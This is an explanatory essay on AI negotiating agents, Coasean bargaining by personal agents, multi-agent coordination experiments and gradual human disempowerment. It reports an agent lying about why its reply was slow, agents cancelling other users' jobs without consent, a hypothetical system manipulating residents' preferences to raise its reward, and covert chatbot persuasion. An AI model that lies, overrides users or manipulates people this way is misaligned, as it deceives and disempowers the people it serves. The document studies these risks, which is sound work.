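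*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns such duties into tests that software can run on a record of the negotiation. An agent must never accept terms worse than its principal's limit, exceed its authority, reveal the principal's confidential information or make false claims. It must also pursue other remedies when the other side stonewalls. Project Deal's agents would sometimes have failed the honesty test. For example, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent falsely said its reply was slow because it had just moved house.

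But an agent can be loyal and still bargain badly. Haiku could have passed all these tests while selling the bike for $38. A government could therefore guarantee everyone an agent of some minimum quality, as many countries provide a lawyer to defendants who can't afford one. The minimum would have to rise as other agents improved, because prices depend on the gap in quality between the two sides' agents. The guarantee might also have to cover computing power. Since users can't judge an agent's quality from their own deals, independent testers could rerun the same trades with different agents, as Anthropic did, and publish the prices each agent gets.

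A neutral mediator could also influence which agents people use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example in which two parties negotiate a contract. Each chooses a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the deal more efficient but costs money and helps the second party claim a larger share.

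| | First party's gain | Second party's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use cheap models, second party uses the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both use strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both use cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Without intervention, the parties end up in the first row, because each does best with a cheap model whatever the other chooses, and the second party always gains by adding the tool to its model. Both would be better off in the second row, but neither can get there alone. If a mediator bans the tool, they end up in the third row, which has the highest total. However, the second party does slightly worse there than in the first row, so the ban favors the first party.

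Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from real bargaining between 13 language models. Restricting both parties to Google's Gemini models, except one outdated version, raised their combined gains by about 11 per cent. Offering vouchers to pairs who followed the mediator's recommendations raised them by about 30 per cent, and the vouchers cost a tenth of the original gains. But if the outdated model was included, the restriction could leave the parties worse off than with no mediation. A mediator would need to keep testing models as they changed, and one that also sold models would have a reason to recommend its own. The combined gains also leave out effects on anyone other than the two parties, such as the neighbours of a building site.

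## A proposal to let personal agents bargain over everyday conflicts

The trades in Project Deal affected only the two people making them. Many everyday activities also affect people who had no say in them, as when trucks use a residential street or a developer puts up a building that the neighbours must look at. These effects are externalities, and governments usually handle them through general rules, such as a ban on trucks. Seb Krier proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI agents negotiate over them instead. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

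### The Coase theorem

The idea comes from Ronald Coase, who in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) considered a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and eat the crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. A rancher who has to pay for the damage will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 a year.

Now suppose the law doesn't make the rancher pay. The farmer would offer him up to $3 a year to give up the third steer, so keeping it means turning down $3. Again, the rancher keeps it only if it earns more than that. The law determines who pays whom, but the herd is the same size either way.

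Economists call the general version the Coase theorem. If rights are clear and there are no transaction costs, people will bargain their way to the outcome with the highest total value, whoever holds the right at the start. Coase thought the assumption of no transaction costs was very unrealistic. He wrote that when factory smoke affects a huge number of people, these costs may be so high that government regulation works better.

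### What the agents would do

Krier expects AGI to remove most of these costs. Each person's agent would learn their preferences over many conversations and negotiate with millions of other agents. For example, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma could set a price for diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery company's agent would compare the price with the cost of a detour, then either pay the residents or send the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, the agents would drop the price to zero.

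Agents could also help large groups act together. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition and naming a single price for letting a factory pollute more. One reader replied on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, that easier bargaining would create new bottlenecks as people bargained more. The reader added that companies often wouldn't find it worthwhile to bargain with individual customers.

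Krier wants two modes of negotiation. In the first, willingness to pay decides the outcome, which he thinks suits commercial matters such as delivery routes. In the second, everyone has an equal vote regardless of wealth, which he considers essential for community values.

Krier also sets nested limits on what an agent may do. The law comes first, so no agent may help its user commit fraud. Within the law, the company that provides the agent can add its own rules, and users who dislike them can switch to a competitor. Within those rules, the agent serves its user. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents, although people in Project Deal seemed not to notice when their agent was weak.

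For people who can't afford a good agent, he suggests "agent vouchers", modelled on Sweden's school vouchers. These would be generous for healthcare choices or democratic decisions, but wouldn't cover arguments about parking. Alternatively, the government could give everyone a basic allowance of computing power to use as they liked.

The state would still define property rights, run the courts and enforce contracts, including the delivery company's promise to pay. It would also ban anything too dangerous to allow at any price, such as making a pathogen. Krier admits that no one can enforce a contract against the state, a problem raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage officials from breaking their promises.

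### Three owners and a developer

One homeowner could hold up a deal for everyone else by demanding an absurd price. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software combines these figures into one offer. Every owner receives the same price, so, in his words, "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

This is wrong even in a simple case. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000 to let a building go up next door, and the project is worth $200,000 to the developer before these payments. All three have to agree, so the common price must be at least $60,000 each.

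| Third owner's figure | Total price | If the project is worth $200,000 | If it is worth $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (honest) | $180,000 | Deal | No deal |
| $65,000 | $195,000 | Deal, with $5,000 more for each owner | No deal |
| $70,000 | $210,000 | No deal | No deal |

The third owner gains by exaggerating their figure as long as the deal still goes through. The others could gain too, since the first owner would also raise the price by entering $65,000. Krier's claim is true only of an owner whose figure stays below someone else's. He is right that the risk of losing the deal discourages exaggeration, but an agent that could predict the developer's limit would know how much it could safely exaggerate.

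If the project is worth only $150,000, the deal fails even when everyone is honest. The building would cost the owners $90,000 in total, so payments of $25,000, $35,000 and $75,000 would leave each of the three owners and the developer $15,000 better off. But if each owner's payment depends on the cost they report, they all have a reason to inflate it.

Under one rule, every owner does best by entering their true figure. The building goes ahead if the three figures add up to no more than the project is worth, and each owner receives the highest figure they could have entered without stopping it. An owner's own figure affects whether the deal happens but not how much they receive if it does. When the project is worth $200,000, the first owner receives $120,000, because the other two figures add up to $80,000. The second receives $130,000 and the third $170,000. These payments total $420,000,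 which is $220,000 more than the project is worth, so somebody else would have to contribute the difference.

Competition solves most of this problem in large markets. Gresik and Satterthwaite explain that a single trader in such a market has no effect on the price and so no reason to misreport. If someone asks too much for an ordinary house, buyers go elsewhere, but a developer who needs the consent of three particular people can't replace one who asks too much.

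### Why cheap negotiation isn't enough

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even with a single buyer and a single seller, no procedure can guarantee trade whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidizes it or someone has to take part at an expected loss. They assumed that each person knows only their own value for the object, that the two values are independent, and that the ranges of possible values overlap.

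The proof covers every possible set of bargaining rules because of the revelation principle. Whatever strategies people would use in a negotiation, they could instead tell a mediator their true values and have the mediator play those strategies for them. So if any negotiation gave perfect results, some procedure in which people told the truth would give them too. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure of this kind gives perfect results.

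Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best available procedure has each person name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller with value $s$ and a buyer with value $b$ will name

$$\text{ask} = \tfrac{2}{3}s + 25, \qquad \text{offer} = \tfrac{2}{3}b + 8\tfrac{1}{3}$$

A seller who values the object at 40 asks for about 52, while a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48. They don't trade, although both could have gained. In general, a buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's, so about 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail. These are the trades with the least to gain, so the loss is only about 16 per cent of the potential benefit.

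Even a fixed price that people can only accept or refuse may work reasonably well. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that such a price can achieve at least half the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. Krier's agents could therefore be very useful in conflicts between two people who would otherwise never negotiate.

The problem is much worse when many people hold a veto. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. It shows that if people's private values are independent, under mild conditions the probability of reaching an efficient "yes" approaches zero as the group grows.

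For example, a plant might cause $100 of harm to each of 500 households and none to another 500, with only the households knowing which group they are in. The plant could pay $70,000 and the total harm is $50,000, so it ought to open. But a single household's claim will hardly affect whether it does, so an unharmed household may as well claim $100 too. Meeting all the claims would then cost $100,000. If the plant instead offers every household $70, the harmed households will veto it.

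Krier expects agents to help most in cases like this. He thinks of transaction costs mainly as the effort of finding people, negotiating and enforcing agreements. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes private information as a fundamental transaction cost in its own right, and faster communication does not reduce it. Krier also argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that planners fail because they lack knowledge that only individuals have. But individuals can exaggerate because only they have this knowledge. If AI systems learned enough about people to catch them exaggerating, a planner could use that knowledge too.

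The result is less bleak if people's losses are related. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a mediator can then use everyone else's reports to judge how plausible each person's claim is, and that efficient decisions become possible again in large groups. However, the cheapest scheme in the basic version of his model compensates harmed residents only if every resident reports harm. Most people with real injuries would get nothing, because the scheme offers them only a tiny chance of a very large payment. Estimating the harm from air-quality measurements and medical evidence would be more practical, but an ordinary regulator could do that too.

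### Taxing the price people name

Krier's first of two defences against absurd prices is a regular tax on whatever price an owner claims. Someone who demanded $10 million to allow a development would have to pay tax on $10 million. In the usual version, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, owners must also sell to anyone who pays their declared price, which stops them from naming a low price to avoid tax. Krier mentions only the tax. Without a duty to sell, owners could declare a low price and raise it when a developer appeared.

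The rate has to be right, too. If a right is worth $v$ to its owner, who declares a price of $p$, the owner's expected gain each year from selling, after tax, is

$$(p-v)\,q(p) - tp$$

where $t$ is the tax rate and $q(p)$ is the chance that someone buys at that price. Starting from an honest declaration, raising the price slightly changes this gain at the rate $q(v)-t$. Honesty is therefore best only if the tax rate equals the chance of a sale. If the tax is lower than that, owners gain by overstating the value, and if it is higher, they gain by understating it.

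Suppose a developer turns up about once every 20 years. The third owner can then expect to gain about $250 a year by claiming $65,000 instead of the true $60,000, and a 1 per cent tax would take back only $50 of that. A 5 per cent tax would remove the advantage, but it would also cost this owner $3,000 a year for honestly reporting a stronger objection to the building than the neighbours have.

With a duty to sell and honest declarations, the $150,000 project could go ahead, because the developer would pay the three owners $90,000 in total. That would be an improvement, but each owner would lose their veto and have to sell at the price they declared. An owner who couldn't afford the tax on a high price would have to declare a low one and accept it if a buyer came along. The parent of a child with asthma, for example, might have to choose between paying a large annual tax and selling their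 right to clean air at a low price.

Krier's other defence, which he considers more important, is that people who block a project would have to compensate those who lose by it, such as the renters who would have lived there. But this would give the renters' agents a reason to exaggerate their losses, and people who have to pay to refuse a project don't really have the right to refuse it.

A simpler solution is to let two of the three owners accept on behalf of everyone. No single owner could then block the deal, but the outvoted owner might receive $20,000 for a loss of $60,000.

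### Nine residents and a noisy firm

Even if agents are honest, willingness to pay depends on wealth. Suppose a firm would pay $1,000 to work noisily at night, and nine residents would each pay $100 for quiet.

| | Support for quiet | Support for noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | $900 | $1,000 | Noise |
| One vote each | 9 votes | 1 vote | Quiet |
| Bargaining if the residents could afford to pay double | $1,800 | $1,000 | Quiet |

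The residents dislike the noise equally in the first and last rows, but in the last row they have more money to spend on stopping it. Voting removes this advantage of wealth, but the result would be the same even if each resident would pay only $1 to stop the noise and the firm faced bankruptcy.

Krier's two modes give opposite results here, so whoever chooses the mode decides the outcome. His distinction between commercial matters and community values doesn't settle which mode to use, because a noisy firm involves both. He also applies the distinction inconsistently. He lists neighbourhood character as a matter for equal voting, but later has a developer buy homeowners' consent to an ugly building and calls this "a simple matter of economics".

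Agent vouchers wouldn't help the residents either, because an agent as good as the firm's would still correctly report that they can pay $900. It might help to give people an equal budget of credits for local disputes, much as everyone in Project Deal had $100 to spend. They could then show how strongly they felt without having to be richer than their neighbours. Krier suggests something close to this, giving everyone some "agent wealth", though someone would have to decide how many credits a firm should get.

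Coalitions have the same limitation. Krier points out that a company is more likely to get away with building a polluting factory in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, a wealthy area near New York. If the favela's residents bargained together, the company couldn't deal with them one at a time. But if each would accept $200 because they badly need the money, 10,000 of them would accept $2 million. Residents of the Hamptons would demand far more, so the factory would still go to the favela.

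### Who holds the right at the start

In the table, the residents have to buy quiet. If they instead have a right to it, the firm has to buy their consent, and the amount they would accept isn't limited by what they can afford to pay. Each might want $150, for a total of $1,350, which is more than the firm would pay, so the street stays quiet. Contrary to the Coase theorem, the outcome depends on who held the right, even though bargaining costs nothing.

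Krier accepts this. He adds that people often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. He says it is an open question whether an agent should correct this tendency or represent it faithfully. The starting point matters even more when people have private information. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that in one standard model, even the most efficient bargaining procedure is biased towards leaving things as they are.

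Krier would start with people's existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics. This avoids designing every right from scratch, but existing rights favour some people over others. Coase quotes English judges who ruled in 1879 that what was a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a wealthy part of London, might not be one in Bermondsey, a district of tanneries. If agents had started bargaining under that rule, the people of Bermondsey might have had to pay for clean air that the residents of Belgrave Square already had a right to.

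New rights would also need some stability, because nobody would build a factory if the right to run it were constantly renegotiated. Krier suggests leaving basic property rights largely fixed while agents renegotiate rules on things like noise and parking. So voters and courts would have to make the most important choices before the bargaining could begin.

### Selling personal rights

Some rights protect choices that most people consider nobody else's business. In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that even a few such rights can conflict with what everyone prefers. In his example, two people, whom he called Prude and Lewd, have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

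| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude dislikes the book but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd would most enjoy making Prude read it. If each decides what to read, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd.

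The three principles produce a cycle like the one over the surplus. Prude's right puts "nobody" above "Prude", unanimity puts "Prude" above "Lewd", and Lewd's right puts "Lewd" above "nobody". Sen proved, in a result known as the liberal paradox, that no aggregation rule can avoid such cycles if it accepts all possible rankings, respects unanimous preferences and lets at least two people each decide one personal matter.

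A common reply is that people can trade their rights. Lewd could agree not to read the book if Prude reads it, and both would be happier with the result. But each would be tempted to cheat, because Prude would still rather not read the book and Lewd would still rather read it than leave it unread. Sen objected that enforcing such a contract would mean policing what people read in private, which itself threatens liberty. He also pointed out that people may have good reasons not to offer or accept the deal; for example, I may want you to read a book without wanting to bargain for control over what you read.

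Capable agents would make this kind of policing easy. In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer's agent examines what a customer eats, then offers a discount if the customer's own agent discourages sugary food. Both sides might gain, and the customer is free to refuse, though refusing is harder for someone who can't afford the full premium. The more of people's private lives agents can monitor, the more such deals become possible. The law could ban trade in certain rights, as many countries ban the sale of votes, but legislators would have to decide which personal choices people may not sell.

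### One agent each or one for everyone

Krier's proposal also depends on agents being able to coordinate when they serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios in which several users had to share a resource. It compared giving each user their own agent with having a single agent serve everyone. In the results below, the separate agents could message each other.

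| Resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for research | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Testing machines for software | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic appointments | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are Anthropic models. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic figures are the share of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who gave up the slot. In a fourth setting, which included group food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

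When agents shared a computing budget, none seemed to take responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. As groups grew from 4 users to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without their consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so scoring agents on total value can reward them for overriding people.

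More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could only share patient notes (81 per cent) than when they could also message each other (70 per cent). In the orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase had almost always been sent the special request, but often hadn't received it by the time it paid. The researchers reran failed orders with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failures, while rerunning the orders without the block fixed 46 per cent.

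Other fixes worked even better. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's clinic result to 95 per cent, above the single agent's. When agents shared a computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value put teams of four and eight ahead of the single agent. But these fixes bring back a leader or a common rule, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be no leader when agents meet in a system nobody designed.

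The experiments didn't test bargaining with money. If the agents had been able to buy and sell computing time, users with unimportant jobs might have sold their share. The simulated users also described the importance of their work honestly, which gave the single agent an advantage it might lose in practice. If one agent divided a real budget, everyone would have a reason to call their own job urgent. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that agents will coordinate well just because they can communicate easily.

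### Making agents keep their promises

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has a programme called *Scaling Trust*, with nearly £50 million to develop ways for agents to make secure agreements. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), borrows Krier's example of a truck paying residents a pollution fee and points out that nobody today would draw up a contract over £0.02 of pollution.

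The programme aims to build tools that help an agent find out what its user wants to protect, negotiate shared terms, choose a secure way to carry them out and report back in a form the user can check. Cryptography and secure hardware could let an agent prove that it has bound itself to an agreement or has deleted confidential data afterwards. ARIA wants agents to make and carry out these agreements directly, without a platform that sees everything and sets the rules.

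These tools could make small agreements much cheaper to enforce, and let people negotiate without revealing their finances or health records. They wouldn't stop the third homeowner from asking for $65,000, because an agent could prove that it had submitted its owner's figure, but not that the owner would have refused less. ARIA has funded some work on negotiation itself, including a short project on whether agents that distrust each other can write and follow their own contracts, described in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* (Marro). But when ARIA revised the thesis in February 2026, it dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core area of research.

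ARIA believes it can make progress on coordination even while agents are "stupid" and "misaligned". That seems right for enforcement, since a contract can bind an agent that isn't trustworthy, but users may still be held to a deal that their agent misunderstood. ARIA also worries that agents skilled in cryptography could collude against people, and that inequality would grow if only some people had access to these tools.

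It plans to open an Arena in early 2027, a physical site in the UK where AI agents will run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The thesis proposes to score agents on how well they complete tasks and follow their users' security policies. To test Krier's proposal, the Arena would also need people who could veto a deal, and a way to compare what those people demanded with what they would actually have accepted.

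## How people could lose influence over the economy and the state, and the proposed remedies

In Krier's proposal, residents have a legal right to refuse a delivery company's trucks, so the company pays them to let the trucks through. Governments protect such rights partly because they need the people who hold them, but they may need those people much less once AI does most of the work. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this loss could become permanent even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

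### The argument step by step

The first premise is that economies and governments broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's labour and thinking. A government that neglects its schools eventually collects less tax, a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a strike works because production stops. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

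The second premise is that AI will remove the dependence and that competition will reward whoever removes it fastest. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, imagine a company that can buy an AI system for $10,000 a year to do a junior employee's job faster and better. They expect companies to first stop hiring junior staff, then lay people off, and eventually replace managers too. A company that keeps its staff out of loyalty would lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

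Third, people's deliberate control over the economy and the state also weakens. Someone without wages has less to spend, and politicians who rely on AI to draft and interpret laws may no longer understand what they are approving. AI systems may also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, a company that profits from addictive products could use AI to get much better at making them.

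Finally, each institution's drift makes the others more likely to drift. A government could protect workers from automation, but companies that profit from it can spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to represent its citizens, and AI also gives it new ways to influence what they think. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose the ability to correct this drift, and perhaps even to secure what they need to survive.

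Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, emphasizes that people could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. The problem comes from what users ask for when they compete with each other, not from a failure of direct alignment, so making the systems more obedient wouldn't fix it.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire too, and the government needs those workers. No democracy has yet had a population whose work it didn't need, so it's unclear whether one would keep its promises to such a population.

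### Who decides what the economy produces

Companies make what people with money will buy, so what the economy produces depends on who gets the income. Suppose 100 people have a total income of 100 units. Everyone earns the same wage, but ten of them own three quarters of the capital (such as companies, land and data centres), and the other 90 own the rest.

| | Total wages | Total capital income | Received by the 90 | Received by the ten |
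|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 64 | 36 |
| Wages mostly gone | 10 | 90 | 31.5 | 68.5 |
| No wages | 0 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| No wages, half of capital income taxed and shared equally | 0 | 100 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Without the tax, the share of spending that the 90 direct falls from nearly two thirds to a quarter. They may not become poorer, since they would receive 250 units instead of 64 if total income grew tenfold. But they would be outbid for land and anything else that AI can't make more of.

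In every row, people still receive all the income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, argues from this that the likely result is extreme inequality among people rather than a loss of power by all of them. Even if AI systems could earn wages, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over.

Mowshowitz replies that owners won't stay in control for long, because a company whose AI has to wait for human decisions will lose to one whose AI doesn't. If AI managers reinvested 80 of the 100 units in more data centres and power plants, people would choose how to spend only 20. Shareholders could still order a bigger payout, as they can today, so this reply works only if companies that pay out more lose to their competitors. Without redistribution, the 90 lose most of their economic influence whether it goes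 to ten owners or to nobody, so the disagreement matters less for them than it seems.

### What oil states show

Some governments already get much of their money from natural resources rather than from their citizens' work. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One reason is that governments have less incentive to invest in schools when better schools don't increase their oil revenue. Drago and Laine predict a similar "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies that live on revenue from AI lose their reason to invest in people.

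However, countries with similar resources have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

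Norway avoided the curse without any such threat. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an effective, fairly honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Another study that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

This is encouraging for established democracies, but none of these countries shows what would happen if a state didn't need its people at all. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of Norway's government revenue. It provides 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, but even there the state needs people to run its ministries and its army. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolts much less threatening, which would remove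 the pressure that seems to have helped people in Oman. As a precedent, they cite the Bronze Age, when the scarcity of bronze for weapons let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield. Iron later armed much larger armies, and economic inequality fell.

### How well AI can persuade

People could keep their money and votes and still lose influence if AI systems shaped what they wanted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI can change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

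| Persuader | Extra agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

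The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to similar speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was making things up.

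AI also changed how much money people gave away. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the policy experiments 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

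Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change the political views of people who haven't agreed to discuss politics. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

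Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion was equivalent to shifting 1 per cent of votes, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation was equivalent to shifting 21 per cent.

The secret persuasion failed partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to attempt it. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People who did see the arguments changed their views only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a whole conversation. Participants also rated the chatbot as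 more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and would drive customers away. This is reassuring about today's chatbots, but the study covered only one issue and used deliberately restrained instructions and a model with no special training in persuasion.

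An AI that someone had given a secret political goal would also have more opportunity to pursue it in some of the systems meant to give people more influence. An AI representative has to discuss policy with its user, and a mediator has to write statements about it, so neither would need to wait for a topic like basic income to come up. Users also couldn't easily leave if a government required them to use one particular system.

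Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could go to whoever can afford the most persuasive systems. Even if everyone had equal access, it could go to the companies that decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

### Preferences the system helped to form

Suppose a city rewards an AI system for giving as many residents as possible what they want. Sixty out of 100 want a clinic and 40 want a road. If the system builds the clinic, it satisfies 60 people. If it first persuades 21 of the clinic's supporters to want the road instead, it can build the road and satisfy 61, earning a higher reward even though most residents originally wanted the clinic.

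The city could score the system on what people wanted before they talked to it or on what they want afterwards, but neither is automatically right. If the city uses their earlier preferences, people can't benefit from learning, for example, that the road would save more lives by getting ambulances to an existing hospital sooner. Using their later preferences rewards the system for manipulating them.

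It would help to know how much a person's final view depends on the AI's instructions. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved supporters of basic income against it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. If the same system can move people either way, their final views depend a lot on who wrote its instructions. Some may still have learned something, since there are good arguments on both sides. But participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so asking people whether they learned something isn't a good test.

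A more practical safeguard is to keep the system that carries out a policy from also persuading people about it or measuring what they want. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly give chatbots the same prompts and check whether the answers have become more political. This should catch a change that affects everyone, but it may miss persuasion that a company aims at particular users.

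### Whether people would notice and resist

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is unlikely everyone would lose power if developers have solved alignment, because leaders can ask a truthful AI adviser where current policies are heading, and it will warn them. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, so they should be able to agree not to compete themselves out of power. The critique's guess is that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

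This seems a good reason to doubt that the leaders themselves would lose control, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. Leaders may see the danger to ordinary people and have no reason to prevent it. Ordinary people could have truthful advisers too, but they could understand a problem and still be unable to solve it. For example, two countries in an arms race can both know they would be better off stopping, and each still be afraid to stop first.

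People may also not want the truth. The same critique tries to give the most plausible version of the argument, using a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies in competing countries. In this scenario, people who profit from giving AI more control come to believe that doing so is right, and they buy assistants that play down the risks. Those who object start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The critique describes this version as more convincing than expected.

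In another objection that Mowshowitz discusses, the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI systems would conspire against people and expects competing systems to keep each other in check. Mowshowitz answers that the argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. He points out that competition between humans stops any one human from taking over but doesn't protect monkeys. On this view, people would be safe only if some of the competing systems cared about them or still needed them.

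Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback loops that make things worse and leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened, such as organizing, protesting and changing laws. Expecting a change can also alter its course, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes depositors withdraw their money and causes the failure. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and major social conflict rather than a smooth decline.

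History supports this, but much past resistance worked because workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to fire. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need people. This also weakens another suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that society can wait and deal with the problem as it appears, with help from better AI. People will understand the problem better later, but they may have less power to address it.

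The critique argues more convincingly that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily a loss. A well-aligned system could carry out people's wishes better than a selfish or badly informed official. The argument depends on whether people could take the decisions back if the system stopped serving them.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to detect and measure disempowerment before it goes too far. Drago and Laine suggest one indicator, the share of government revenue that comes from companies rather than people. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A rise towards the share that some oil states get from oil would be a warning sign.

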